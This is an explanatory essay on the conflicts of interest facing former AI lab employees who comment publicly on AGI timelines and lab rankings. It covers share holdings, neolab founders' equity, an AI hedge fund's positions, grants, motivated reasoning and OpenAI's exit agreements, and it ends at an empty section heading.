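# Conflicts of interest in former AI lab employees' commentary on AGI

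## Former lab researchers as public experts, and what a conflict of interest is

People who have worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI developers often continue to comment publicly on AI after they leave. Reporters ask them when machines will match human intelligence and which company is likely to get there first, and investors and officials read the answers. Most readers cannot check those answers, so they rely on what they know about the speaker, which is usually one line of biography such as "former DeepMind" or "ex-OpenAI".

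On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of its AI lab Google DeepMind, would stop running the lab and become its chairman. Rohan Anil wrote on X, "Pour one out for the big G, it's so over." Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted the post and described Anil as a former distinguished engineer at Google and as co-founder of a new AI company, Core Automation.

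"Former Google" is a credential because a senior engineer has seen the company's work from the inside, and most people with opinions about Google have not. But someone who spent years at a company may also still have friends there, own shares in it, or hold a grudge against it, so the label is a warning too. In Anil's case, the other half of the description, the new company, matters at least as much as the old job.

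### Two kinds of claim

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are the best available or close to it, though it is not always clear which companies qualify. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) counted six in its yearly report on hiring (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere). It left out Meta's AI division because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta.

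Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though usage varies. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) used the term for systems that outperform humans on most tasks, which is a higher standard. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as a probability by some date. Two forecasters can give dates years apart only because they define AGI differently.

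Former lab staff comment on both AGI timelines and particular labs' advantages, and the two subjects call for different evidence. A timeline is a forecast about the whole field, so someone who worked at one lab has seen only part of what matters, and nobody can check the forecast until the date arrives. A lab's advantages (its chips, its staff, its unreleased models) are current facts that an employee may have known. Outsiders can check some of them too. For example, Axios noted in August 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro, a version of Google's main AI model, was months behind schedule.

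Claims about Google and claims about AGI timelines also involve different stakes. If people believe that Google is finished, companies that compete with it for staff and customers gain. A short AGI timeline could help every lab that is raising money, including Google, and could equally help campaigners who want to slow all of them down. So a speaker with an obvious stake in one question may have hardly any in the other. Anil's post was only about Google. Josh Engels, who left DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2026, wrote that he saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, which is a forecast about the field and doesn't depend on Google's survival. "Google will get to AGI first" requires a view about both dates and the ranking of labs, and a speaker could have good grounds for one and be guessing at the other.

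### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the worry was drug company money. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

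In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work and made a small but important change to the definition. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. Thompson's phrase "tends to be influenced" can sound like a finding about people, whereas "creates a risk" describes their situation. The committee explained that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. A doctor who says money would never affect a prescription may be telling the truth and still have a conflict.

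The committee drew the line there because outsiders can seldom find out why someone reached a judgement, and a serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. The same applies to commentary on AI. Anyone can establish that Anil co-founded a company, but nobody else can establish why he thinks Google is done for.

For a commentator on AI, the primary interest is getting the answer right. A secondary interest is anything else the speaker stands to gain or lose, such as money, career, loyalty or reputation. The Institute of Medicine committee listed professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends and colleagues alongside money, and called most such interests legitimate within limits. It explained that rules concentrate on money because money is easier to count and regulate, and it did not think money necessarily more corrupting than the rest. This point is particularly relevant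 to AI research, where status, ambition and ideological differences can weigh as much as pay when researchers choose between labs, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

The medical definition does not fit former lab employees perfectly. A doctor owes a duty to a patient, and a hospital can enforce rules about it, but a former engineer posting on X owes readers no professional duty. Lawyers who use the term in its older sense, which comes from the law on trustees and others who must act on someone else's behalf, would probably say that the engineer has no conflict of interest. The wider sense is more useful here because readers rely on former employees' judgements about AGI even without such a duty. In this sense, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does.

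AI researchers have also had less practice than doctors at declaring conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from the three main machine learning conferences of 2015 to 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the papers with purely academic authors acknowledged a company. Only three papers in the whole collection carried an explicit conflict of interest statement, though the search looked for set phrases and would have missed a declaration worded differently. An acknowledgement that thanks Google for a grant also partly discloses a conflict.

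Conflict of interest, bias and error need separate names because people arguing about former employees conflate them. Anil, for example, had a conflict of interest because he was commenting on Google while building a company in the same industry.

Bias is an actual distortion of someone's judgement. The clearest cases again come from medicine. Hagendorff and Meding recount that physicians assumed small gifts did not significantly influence their behaviour, but studies showed that they did. The physicians believed what they said because they were unaware of the influence, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that someone is unbiased.

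People can be wrong without having a conflict of interest, as some investors in Google were. investingLive's *The market increasingly thinks that Google is losing the AI race again* (2026) reports that the shares fell from $150 to $85 around 2023 on fears that AI would replace search, and from $207 to $146 in early 2025 on fears that Google was floundering in the AI race. By June 2026 they had been as high as $404. A share price is a poor measure of who has the best model, but people who sold at $85 had their own money at stake in judging the price correctly, and they still got it badly wrong.

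Any of these can occur without the others. If Google does drop out of the race, Anil will have been right even though he had a conflict of interest.

### A past job and a continuing tie

The technology writer M.G. Siegler also commented on Google's August upheaval. He disclosed that he had been a general partner at GV, Google's venture fund, for 11 years, had left a couple of years earlier, and had no inside information. This is a good disclosure because it covers his old job, how long ago it ended, and whether he still has inside knowledge. It does not mention shares or any remaining stake in the fund's investments. The omission is not evidence that he has either, but it means readers can't tell from the disclosure whether he still has a financial interest.

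Past employment alone may leave someone with affection or resentment toward a lab, but it does not necessarily mean they gain anything today if the audience believes their claims. A continuing tie is a link to the former employer that outlasts the job, such as shares, a contract, funding or close friends on the staff. If the speaker still owns shares, for example, what they say about the company can affect the value of those shares.

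A contract works differently because it limits what a person can say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November 2026 on researchers whose confidentiality agreements (NDAs) restricted what they could discuss publicly. A former employee under such an agreement might speak candidly about everything it allows and still leave listeners with a lopsided picture.

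A new job at a competitor is a secondary interest without being a tie to the old employer at all. This is where the phrase "former Google" becomes least informative, because the same past can push in opposite directions. Take two engineers who leave on the same afternoon. One keeps a large holding of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and does better if the world thinks Google is ahead. The other sells up, founds a rival, and finds it easier to hire and raise money if the world thinks Google is behind. A newspaper would introduce them with identical words. (An engineer who kept the shares and also founded the rival would be harder still to read.)

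Former employees' feelings about a company also differ. Writing about the same events that led Anil to write the company off, Siegler, who spent 11 years at Google's fund, said that a shake-up can sometimes be a good thing. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind over Google's military contracts, told Axios in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that Hassabis lacked the consistent internal presence that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have. The public record supports describing Turner as aggrieved, and also as someone who takes his principles seriously enough to give up a job at DeepMind over them. Readers may need to correct for Turner's past, or Siegler's, but they do not know by how much or, without more facts, in which direction.

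### How many researchers moved in 2026

Many commentators are former lab researchers because researchers change employers so often. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of these workers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

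The ratio shows that DeepMind was still growing, though more slowly for its size than the younger labs. It doesn't show a rush to leave, because it falls when a company hires fewer people as well as when more people leave. The ratio is therefore consistent with Google's statement to Axios that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

Where former employees go matters more to readers of their commentary. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 60% joined one of three direct competitors (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Describing one of them as "former DeepMind" when they comment on Google is accurate, but it omits that a competitor now pays them.

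Prominent people made the same moves in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind.

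Others founded neolabs, new AI research companies usually started by people from a frontier lab. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Founders like these raise money largely on the strength of their old jobs. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) explained that investors prize what founders learned working at the forefront of AI development. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* made the same point about Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion before it had released anything. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company with about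 20 former OpenAI staff.

Some former employees also return to the labs they left. Barret Zoph left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and by June was leaving it a second time. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, announced her departure from Thinking Machines in July and within days was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. With moves this frequent, an expert's stated affiliation can be out of date by the time an interview is published.

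A smaller group left because they were worried about the technology. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* described the resignation of Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who built tools for chip design, and named six others who had recently left Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI over safety concerns. One of the six, Engels, said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The same two-word description would introduce both Engels and a researcher who joins a rival ahead of its stock market listing, although their situations are different.

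Readers tend to respond to former lab researchers in one of three ways. Some discount whatever former staff say about the labs because they think too many of them have a stake in the answer. Others trust them more than outsiders, as The A.V. Club did when it described the people under Google's confidentiality agreements as those who know the products best. Still others try to judge the argument regardless of who is making it, which works only for the parts they can check.

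## The financial interests that remain after leaving a lab

AI labs pay researchers partly in shares, so people who leave often keep a financial stake in the lab. Most former staff have no public record showing whether they still hold one. The main exceptions are people who have founded companies, who announce their funding, and people who run investment funds, who have to file their holdings.

### Alphabet shares

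Google gives staff shares in Alphabet. The shares vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, usually over several years. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Alphabet is publicly traded, so a former employee can sell vested shares on any trading day.

Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, reported that Google had awarded top DeepMind researchers special stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that vest on an accelerated schedule, to stop rivals such as Meta from luring them away. Faster vesting lets researchers who leave anyway take more of the award with them. Kahn thought the recipients probably included Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, who left in June for OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, but there is no public record of what either holds now.

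Former Google employees who still hold Alphabet shares benefit if investors believe Google is ahead in AI. The belief that AGI is near raises the value of those shares only to the extent that investors expect Google to profit from AGI. The belief that current methods are stuck would probably lower it, since Google has pledged up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 to support its AI plans, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*.

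One former Google employee has declared a financial interest in the company. In *Google*, an issue of the newsletter 94040, they argued that the August shake-up was good for Gemini because the company now needed engineers who enjoy improving language models in large teams more than it needed academic researchers. The piece ends with the disclaimer "Long GOOG", which means the writer gains if Alphabet's shares rise. Readers can allow for that, although they don't know how large the holding is.

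### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Shares in a private company are much harder to sell. The owner usually has to wait for the company to organise a sale, or find a private buyer whom the company will accept. OpenAI is still private. Earlier in 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a sale for employees at $687.69 a share, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reported. An initial public offering (IPO), which would list OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange, would make selling easier, but in September Altman ruled one out for 2026. He told an interviewer that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment first, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. The IPO window has moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

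Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and was worth $1.76 trillion by the end of the day. Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead.

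Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explained that the staged release of shares from the lock-up also covers former employees and consultants. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* noted that some staff sold part of their holdings privately before the listing. A former employee who did not sell then probably still owns most of their shares in early December 2026, even if they would rather sell.

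These holdings can be very large. Hill, a platform that tracks private company shares, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96% of the staff, had holdings worth more than $1 million each at the IPO price, and that about 600 had more than $100 million (TRT Haber, *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*). Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that the prospect of such gains had kept people from leaving.

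A shareholder in either company has a financial reason to say that the company is ahead, and a stronger reason than an Alphabet shareholder to say that AGI is near, because neither company has a business like Google's search advertising to fall back on. But if AGI is near and dangerous, governments may restrict it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, projected that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, but only $420 billion under heavy restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. So a shareholder who says that AGI is close and calls for tight regulation may be arguing against their own financial interest.

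A former Google researcher may also own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. The Straits Times article listed the money to be made from an upcoming IPO among the reasons Google staff had moved to the two companies, but that doesn't establish why any one person moved. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, thought money was unlikely to explain Jumper's move. Whatever the motive, a DeepMind researcher who joins Anthropic and receives its shares gains a financial interest in Google falling behind.

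### Founders' shares in neolabs

Founders receive their shares when they set up the company, at almost no cost. The shares' value rises or falls on paper each time new investors agree on a price. Most neolabs have no product yet, so investors are paying for the founders' reputations and a thesis about what other labs are getting wrong.

For several neolabs the thesis is that current methods are stuck:

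- David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence sees language models as fundamentally limited because they learn from human knowledge, and wants to build AI that learns by trial and error, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.
- Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded after leaving OpenAI and which Rohan Anil co-founded, is working on replacements for today's training methods and for the transformer, the design behind current language models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* quoted Tworek's view that deep learning research "is done".
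- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1.03 billion for a company that promises technology better at handling the real world than products like ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported.
- Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million, told Fortune (2026) that most labs won't keep quadrupling the size of their models because the architecture is reaching saturation.

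All four would find it harder to raise money if investors believed that larger versions of current models would be enough. None of them claims that AI in general has stalled, and Silver's stated aim is superintelligence. Such a founder benefits most from claiming that AGI is within reach, but only by the founder's own method.

Other neolabs sell the promise of faster research. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop aims to have AI agents run the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and learning from the result. It closed a $1.2 billion first round on 2 December, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Dean wrote that each member of the team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) pointed out that the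 company had given no data to support this. The claim may well be true, but it helps to sell the company and outsiders can't check it.

Valuations of these companies can change very quickly. Ineffable's widely reported $5.1 billion valuation came from a two-part round. Investors including Sequoia first put in $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, Sequoia and others put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, more than 70 times the first, although the company still had no product or revenue, according to a Forbes investigation republished in Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026). Core Automation raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation and by May was discussing a round at about $4 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation, but Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded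 by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* relayed a Business Insider report that it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation, weeks after seeking it at around $10 billion.

Google owns part of several of these companies, so their founders may not gain from criticizing it. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing. Inc. Russia reported that Google also invested in Ineffable, and *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google Cloud is Ineffable's infrastructure partner. Google's venture fund co-led a $650 million round for a third neolab, Recursive Superintelligence, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Dean seems to have left on good terms, according to The Week's *Google*, and has obvious reasons to stay on them. The reported investors in Core Automation are Nvidia, Spark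 Capital and Accel, so as far as the public record shows, Anil did not risk offending a Google-linked investor by writing that Google was "so over".

More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and is one of the most quoted commentators on AI. The size of their stakes is not public. While still at Google, Dean personally backed 37 AI start-ups in about two years, according to Fortune (2025). One was Perplexity, whose search product competes with Google's.

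Founders often believed their theses before they owned the shares, so ownership alone doesn't show why they hold those beliefs. Silver had already argued, in a paper with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that AI would come to learn mainly from its own experience. Tworek left OpenAI saying that the research he wanted to do was no longer possible there. People who think current methods are stuck are the most likely to start companies on that basis. The shares matter more later, if evidence emerges against the thesis, because a founder who changes their mind could lose the company.

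### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner has the best-documented financial interest of any former lab researcher. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. That June he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and a few months later he founded a hedge fund of the same name. He has put nearly all his wealth into it, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tähtisijoittaja Leopold Aschenbrenner loi menestyvän AGI-rahaston* (2026).

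The fund grew to $45 billion, then nearly collapsed in July after a fall in AI shares, which it had bought partly with borrowed money. It shrank to about $10 billion. Large US fund managers must report certain holdings every quarter, and the fund's latest report, filed on 16 November, covers its positions on 30 September. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* describes those positions.

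| Position on 30 September 2026 | Type | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI (AI computing) | Shares | $440.7 million |
| CleanSpark | Shares | $38.9 million |
| IREN | Shares | $21.6 million |
| Bitdeer Technologies | Shares | $20.3 million |
| Fermi | Shares | $11.3 million |
| Bloom Energy | Call options | $389.2 million |
| Nebius Group (AI computing) | Call options | $332.6 million |
| SanDisk | Call options | $182.7 million |
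| Roundhill Memory ETF | Call options | $140.3 million |

A call option pays off if the share price rises far enough. The filing lists options at the value of the underlying shares, which is usually much more than the fund paid for the options. It also leaves out stakes in unlisted companies, the largest of which was in Anthropic, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. Aschenbrenner is also married to the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Hindustan Times article.

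Most of these positions gain if AI companies keep buying computing power, memory and electricity. In November, Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter in which he forecast, among other things, that Claude would automate 95% of Anthropic's research within a year (summarised in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*). Investors who believed this would be more confident that demand for all three would last.

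Shares in SharonAI rose more than 50% after the letter circulated. The fund's stake had been worth $440.7 million in September, but the shares lost 58% in October and another 11% in early November, which would have left the stake worth about $165 million. If the fund still held all of it, a 50% rise would have added about $80 million to its value. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but a widely read letter can affect a small company's share price.

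Aschenbrenner has bet his own fortune on his forecast, which is good evidence that he believes it. His fund loses money when he misjudges share prices, as it did in July. But it could still profit for years from a mistaken forecast of AGI, because share prices can keep rising until the mistake becomes clear.

### Paid calls and grants

Expert networks arrange paid conversations between investors and industry insiders. Tegus, one of these firms, also sells transcripts of such calls. The 94040 newsletter quoted a Tegus interview from early 2023 in which a former DeepMind researcher described colleagues there arguing over who would be first or last author on a paper. The researcher said that OpenAI had dropped that system and hired exceptional engineers to build products.

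The expert is paid for their time on a call, so the fee doesn't depend on whether they think Google will win. But the fee does give them a reason to seem well informed, since investors have little use for someone who keeps saying "I don't know" or whose knowledge is out of date. Readers also can't find out whether the DeepMind researcher, who is anonymous, owned Alphabet shares or had already joined a rival.

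Other former lab staff work for think tanks and advocacy groups, which depend on donors. A large share of future donations may come from people who got rich at the labs. Seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations, according to a June briefing by AICV (2026), a local AI group in California. The briefing valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. It isn't clear how much of this money will go to groups that comment on AI.

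A researcher at a group funded by Anthropic shareholders may own no shares and still have an employer whose budget grows when Anthropic's valuation does. A donor worried about AGI is also more likely to fund a group that thinks AGI is close. Grants therefore tend to reward the view that AGI is near and to make criticism of the donor's own lab awkward. But many donors would say they want to fund criticism, and a group that never criticised the labs would lose credibility.

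People can also hold a think-tank title while earning a lab salary. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, remained a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when he joined OpenAI in June to run a policy unit.

### Which claims each interest rewards

The table takes each interest separately and asks what would happen to it if investors or donors came to believe the claim.

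| Interest | "AGI is near" | "My old lab is ahead" | "Current methods are stuck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet shares, held by a former Google employee | Gains a little | Gains | Probably loses |
| OpenAI or Anthropic shares, held by a former employee of that company | Gains, unless heavy regulation follows | Gains | Loses |
| OpenAI or Anthropic shares, held by a former Google employee | Gains, unless heavy regulation follows | Loses | Loses |
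| Founder's shares in a neolab with a new method | Gains if its own method gets the credit | Usually loses | Gains |
| Founder's shares in a neolab that automates research | Gains | Usually loses | Depends on the methods it uses |
| Aschenbrenner's fund | Gains | Probably loses, since he left OpenAI and the fund has backed Anthropic | Loses |
| Paid calls with investors | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
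| Grants from donors with AI wealth | Usually gains | Depends on the donor's lab | Usually loses |

The table shows only the direction of each interest, and the amounts of money involved differ enormously. Suppose a former Google engineer owns $2 million of Alphabet shares and posts that Google is winning. The engineer gains $20,000 if the share price rises 1%, but Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so the post would have to add tens of billions to its value. A former employee's opinion will hardly ever move the price that much, although real news can. The shares fell more than 5% after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures, which would have cost this engineer over $100,000.

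If a founder owns 20% of a neolab and a persuasive thesis adds $100 million to its valuation, the founder gains $20 million on paper, a thousand times the engineer's gain. An increase of $100 million is plausible, since it is about 2% of Ineffable's headline valuation. The founder also has to persuade only a handful of investors, whereas Alphabet's share price depends on the whole market.

The founder can't easily spend that $20 million, and the company may never be worth what the latest investors paid. But a high valuation is useful immediately because founders use the headlines about it to attract researchers and the next round of investors, as the Forbes investigation described.

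### How a small holding can affect an opinion

The engineer with $2 million in Alphabet therefore has almost no financial reason to mislead anyone. A more likely problem is motivated reasoning, the tendency to check welcome evidence less strictly than unwelcome evidence. Even with no hope of moving the share price, an engineer who is pleased when Google does well will tend to see a good benchmark result as a sign of strength and a delayed model as a scheduling problem.

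A well-known experiment shows that being assigned a side can bias people's predictions even when they are rewarded for accuracy. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. When people learned their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it afterward, the gap was about $6,900.

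The participants couldn't influence the judge and were rewarded for accuracy. They still leaned towards their own side, apparently because knowing their side changed how they read the evidence. Lab employees know which company's shares they own throughout the years when they form their opinions of it. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for them, since arguing one side of a lawsuit is more partisan than owning shares, nor does it show that any particular person is biased. But it fits the finding that doctors underestimated the influence of small gifts, and it suggests that an honest former employee with a modest holding could be wrong in a predictable direction.

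### Selling the shares or giving them away

Former employees can get rid of these interests, so they are not necessarily still shareholders. Someone who has left Google, for example, can sell every Alphabet share in a few minutes and then has no financial interest in praising the company.

Selling works less well for the other interests. OpenAI shareholders have to wait for a chance to sell, Anthropic shareholders can sell only in stages, and a founder who sold all their shares would alarm the other investors. Selling also cannot change how someone interpreted the evidence while they owned the shares, although it removes the reason to keep interpreting it that way.

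Former employees can also replace one financial interest with another. Aschenbrenner gave up almost $1 million of OpenAI options when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This removed his financial reason to flatter OpenAI, but within months he had founded a fund that gave him a far larger stake in whether his forecasts came true.

Silver has said that he will give all his income from Ineffable to charity. If he does, personal enrichment is a poor explanation for what he says about language models. But the charities will receive more if Ineffable is worth more, and Silver has called the company his life's work, so he still has strong reasons to want its thesis to be true.

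## Who speaks after leaving a lab and who stays silent

Most people who leave a frontier lab never comment on it in public. If those who do comment see the lab differently from those who don't, readers will get a false picture of what insiders think, even if every speaker is honest and owns no shares. Contracts and people's reasons for leaving both contribute to this selection effect.

### What departing staff sign

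A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to reveal what they learned on the job, and it usually still applies after they leave. A former engineer who knows how good an unreleased model is can't say so, whether it is superb or disappointing. The engineer can still give an opinion, but has to leave out the best evidence for it.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids a former employee from criticising the company, even using only public information. Praise is still allowed, so these agreements bias public commentary in the company's favour. Confidentiality can have a similar effect indirectly, because labs tend to publish their good news themselves, which leaves former employees free to discuss it.

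A non-compete clause stops someone from working for a rival for a set period. Some employers pay people to stay at home during that time, which the British call garden leave. Neither arrangement restricts what people say, but someone on garden leave is still paid by the lab and may prefer not to annoy it until the payments end, even if reporters already call them a former employee.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

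OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign unusually strict agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the terms. People who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone. They accepted liability for all damages to the company from a breach and agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Staff from the years after 2019, whose pay included equity, also risked losing equity that had already vested.

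Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build AGI responsibly. According to his public statement, reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*OpenAI #8*), he had 60 days to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose his vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI in future was worth more to them. He told the company that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

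In May, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who ran a team with him on controlling superhuman AI. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, who wrote that "speculation filled the void" because no former employee was talking. Piper attributed their silence to OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen. The agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and merely acknowledging that it existed would break it, according to her 17 May report, quoted in Willison (2024).

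Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologised for the threat to take back equity and wrote that he hadn't known about it, according to Gizmodo. On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents, including April 2023 incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed the papers, and Piper reported that several passages gave the company nearly arbitrary power. His signature doesn't prove he had read those passages, but it made his denial harder to accept.

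OpenAI then emailed its former staff. In some emails it released people from the non-disparagement clause, while in others it said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. One former employee noticed that their email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release would have been a breach. They wrote to OpenAI's HR department to ask if they could mention the release, and the department gave them permission.

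*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. The post inferred that OpenAI had probably not released everyone. But Piper, who had stayed in touch with many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely and that most people had not mentioned it in public. If she was right, it was a mistake to infer from former employees' silence that they were gagged, just as it had earlier been a mistake to infer that they were content.

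On 4 June, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They called on AI companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to vested equity, against people who criticise the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
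- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two of the seven who had left.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the letter a serious error. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, which could itself be dangerous. He also argued that labs had always let their staff voice worries about AGI in public, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit. But if Achiam was even roughly right, people at the labs have long been freer to say that AGI is dangerous than to reveal the facts behind that view.

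### Why few revelations followed

Little new criticism came out after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out in June 2024. This suggests the clause had not been suppressing much criticism. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so limited. It also observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content with the company under Altman.

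Beth Barnes, who had signed the OpenAI agreement and went on to lead research at METR, described in the comments on the LessWrong post what discouraged criticism of labs. She had never realized that OpenAI could take her equity, and she assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She felt more constrained by her confidentiality agreement, which any criticism based on what she had seen inside OpenAI would have broken. She added that labs could also punish critics informally, such as by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critics' friends on staff, and that many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

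All those pressures remained after OpenAI's reversal. Barnes is only one former employee, and she had sold her shares by then, so the clause may have deterred people with millions of dollars at stake more than it deterred her. Still, her account fits what happened after the release better than the idea that non-disparagement terms alone kept everyone quiet. It is also consistent with Platformer's observation, because some people had no serious complaint to make.

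### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

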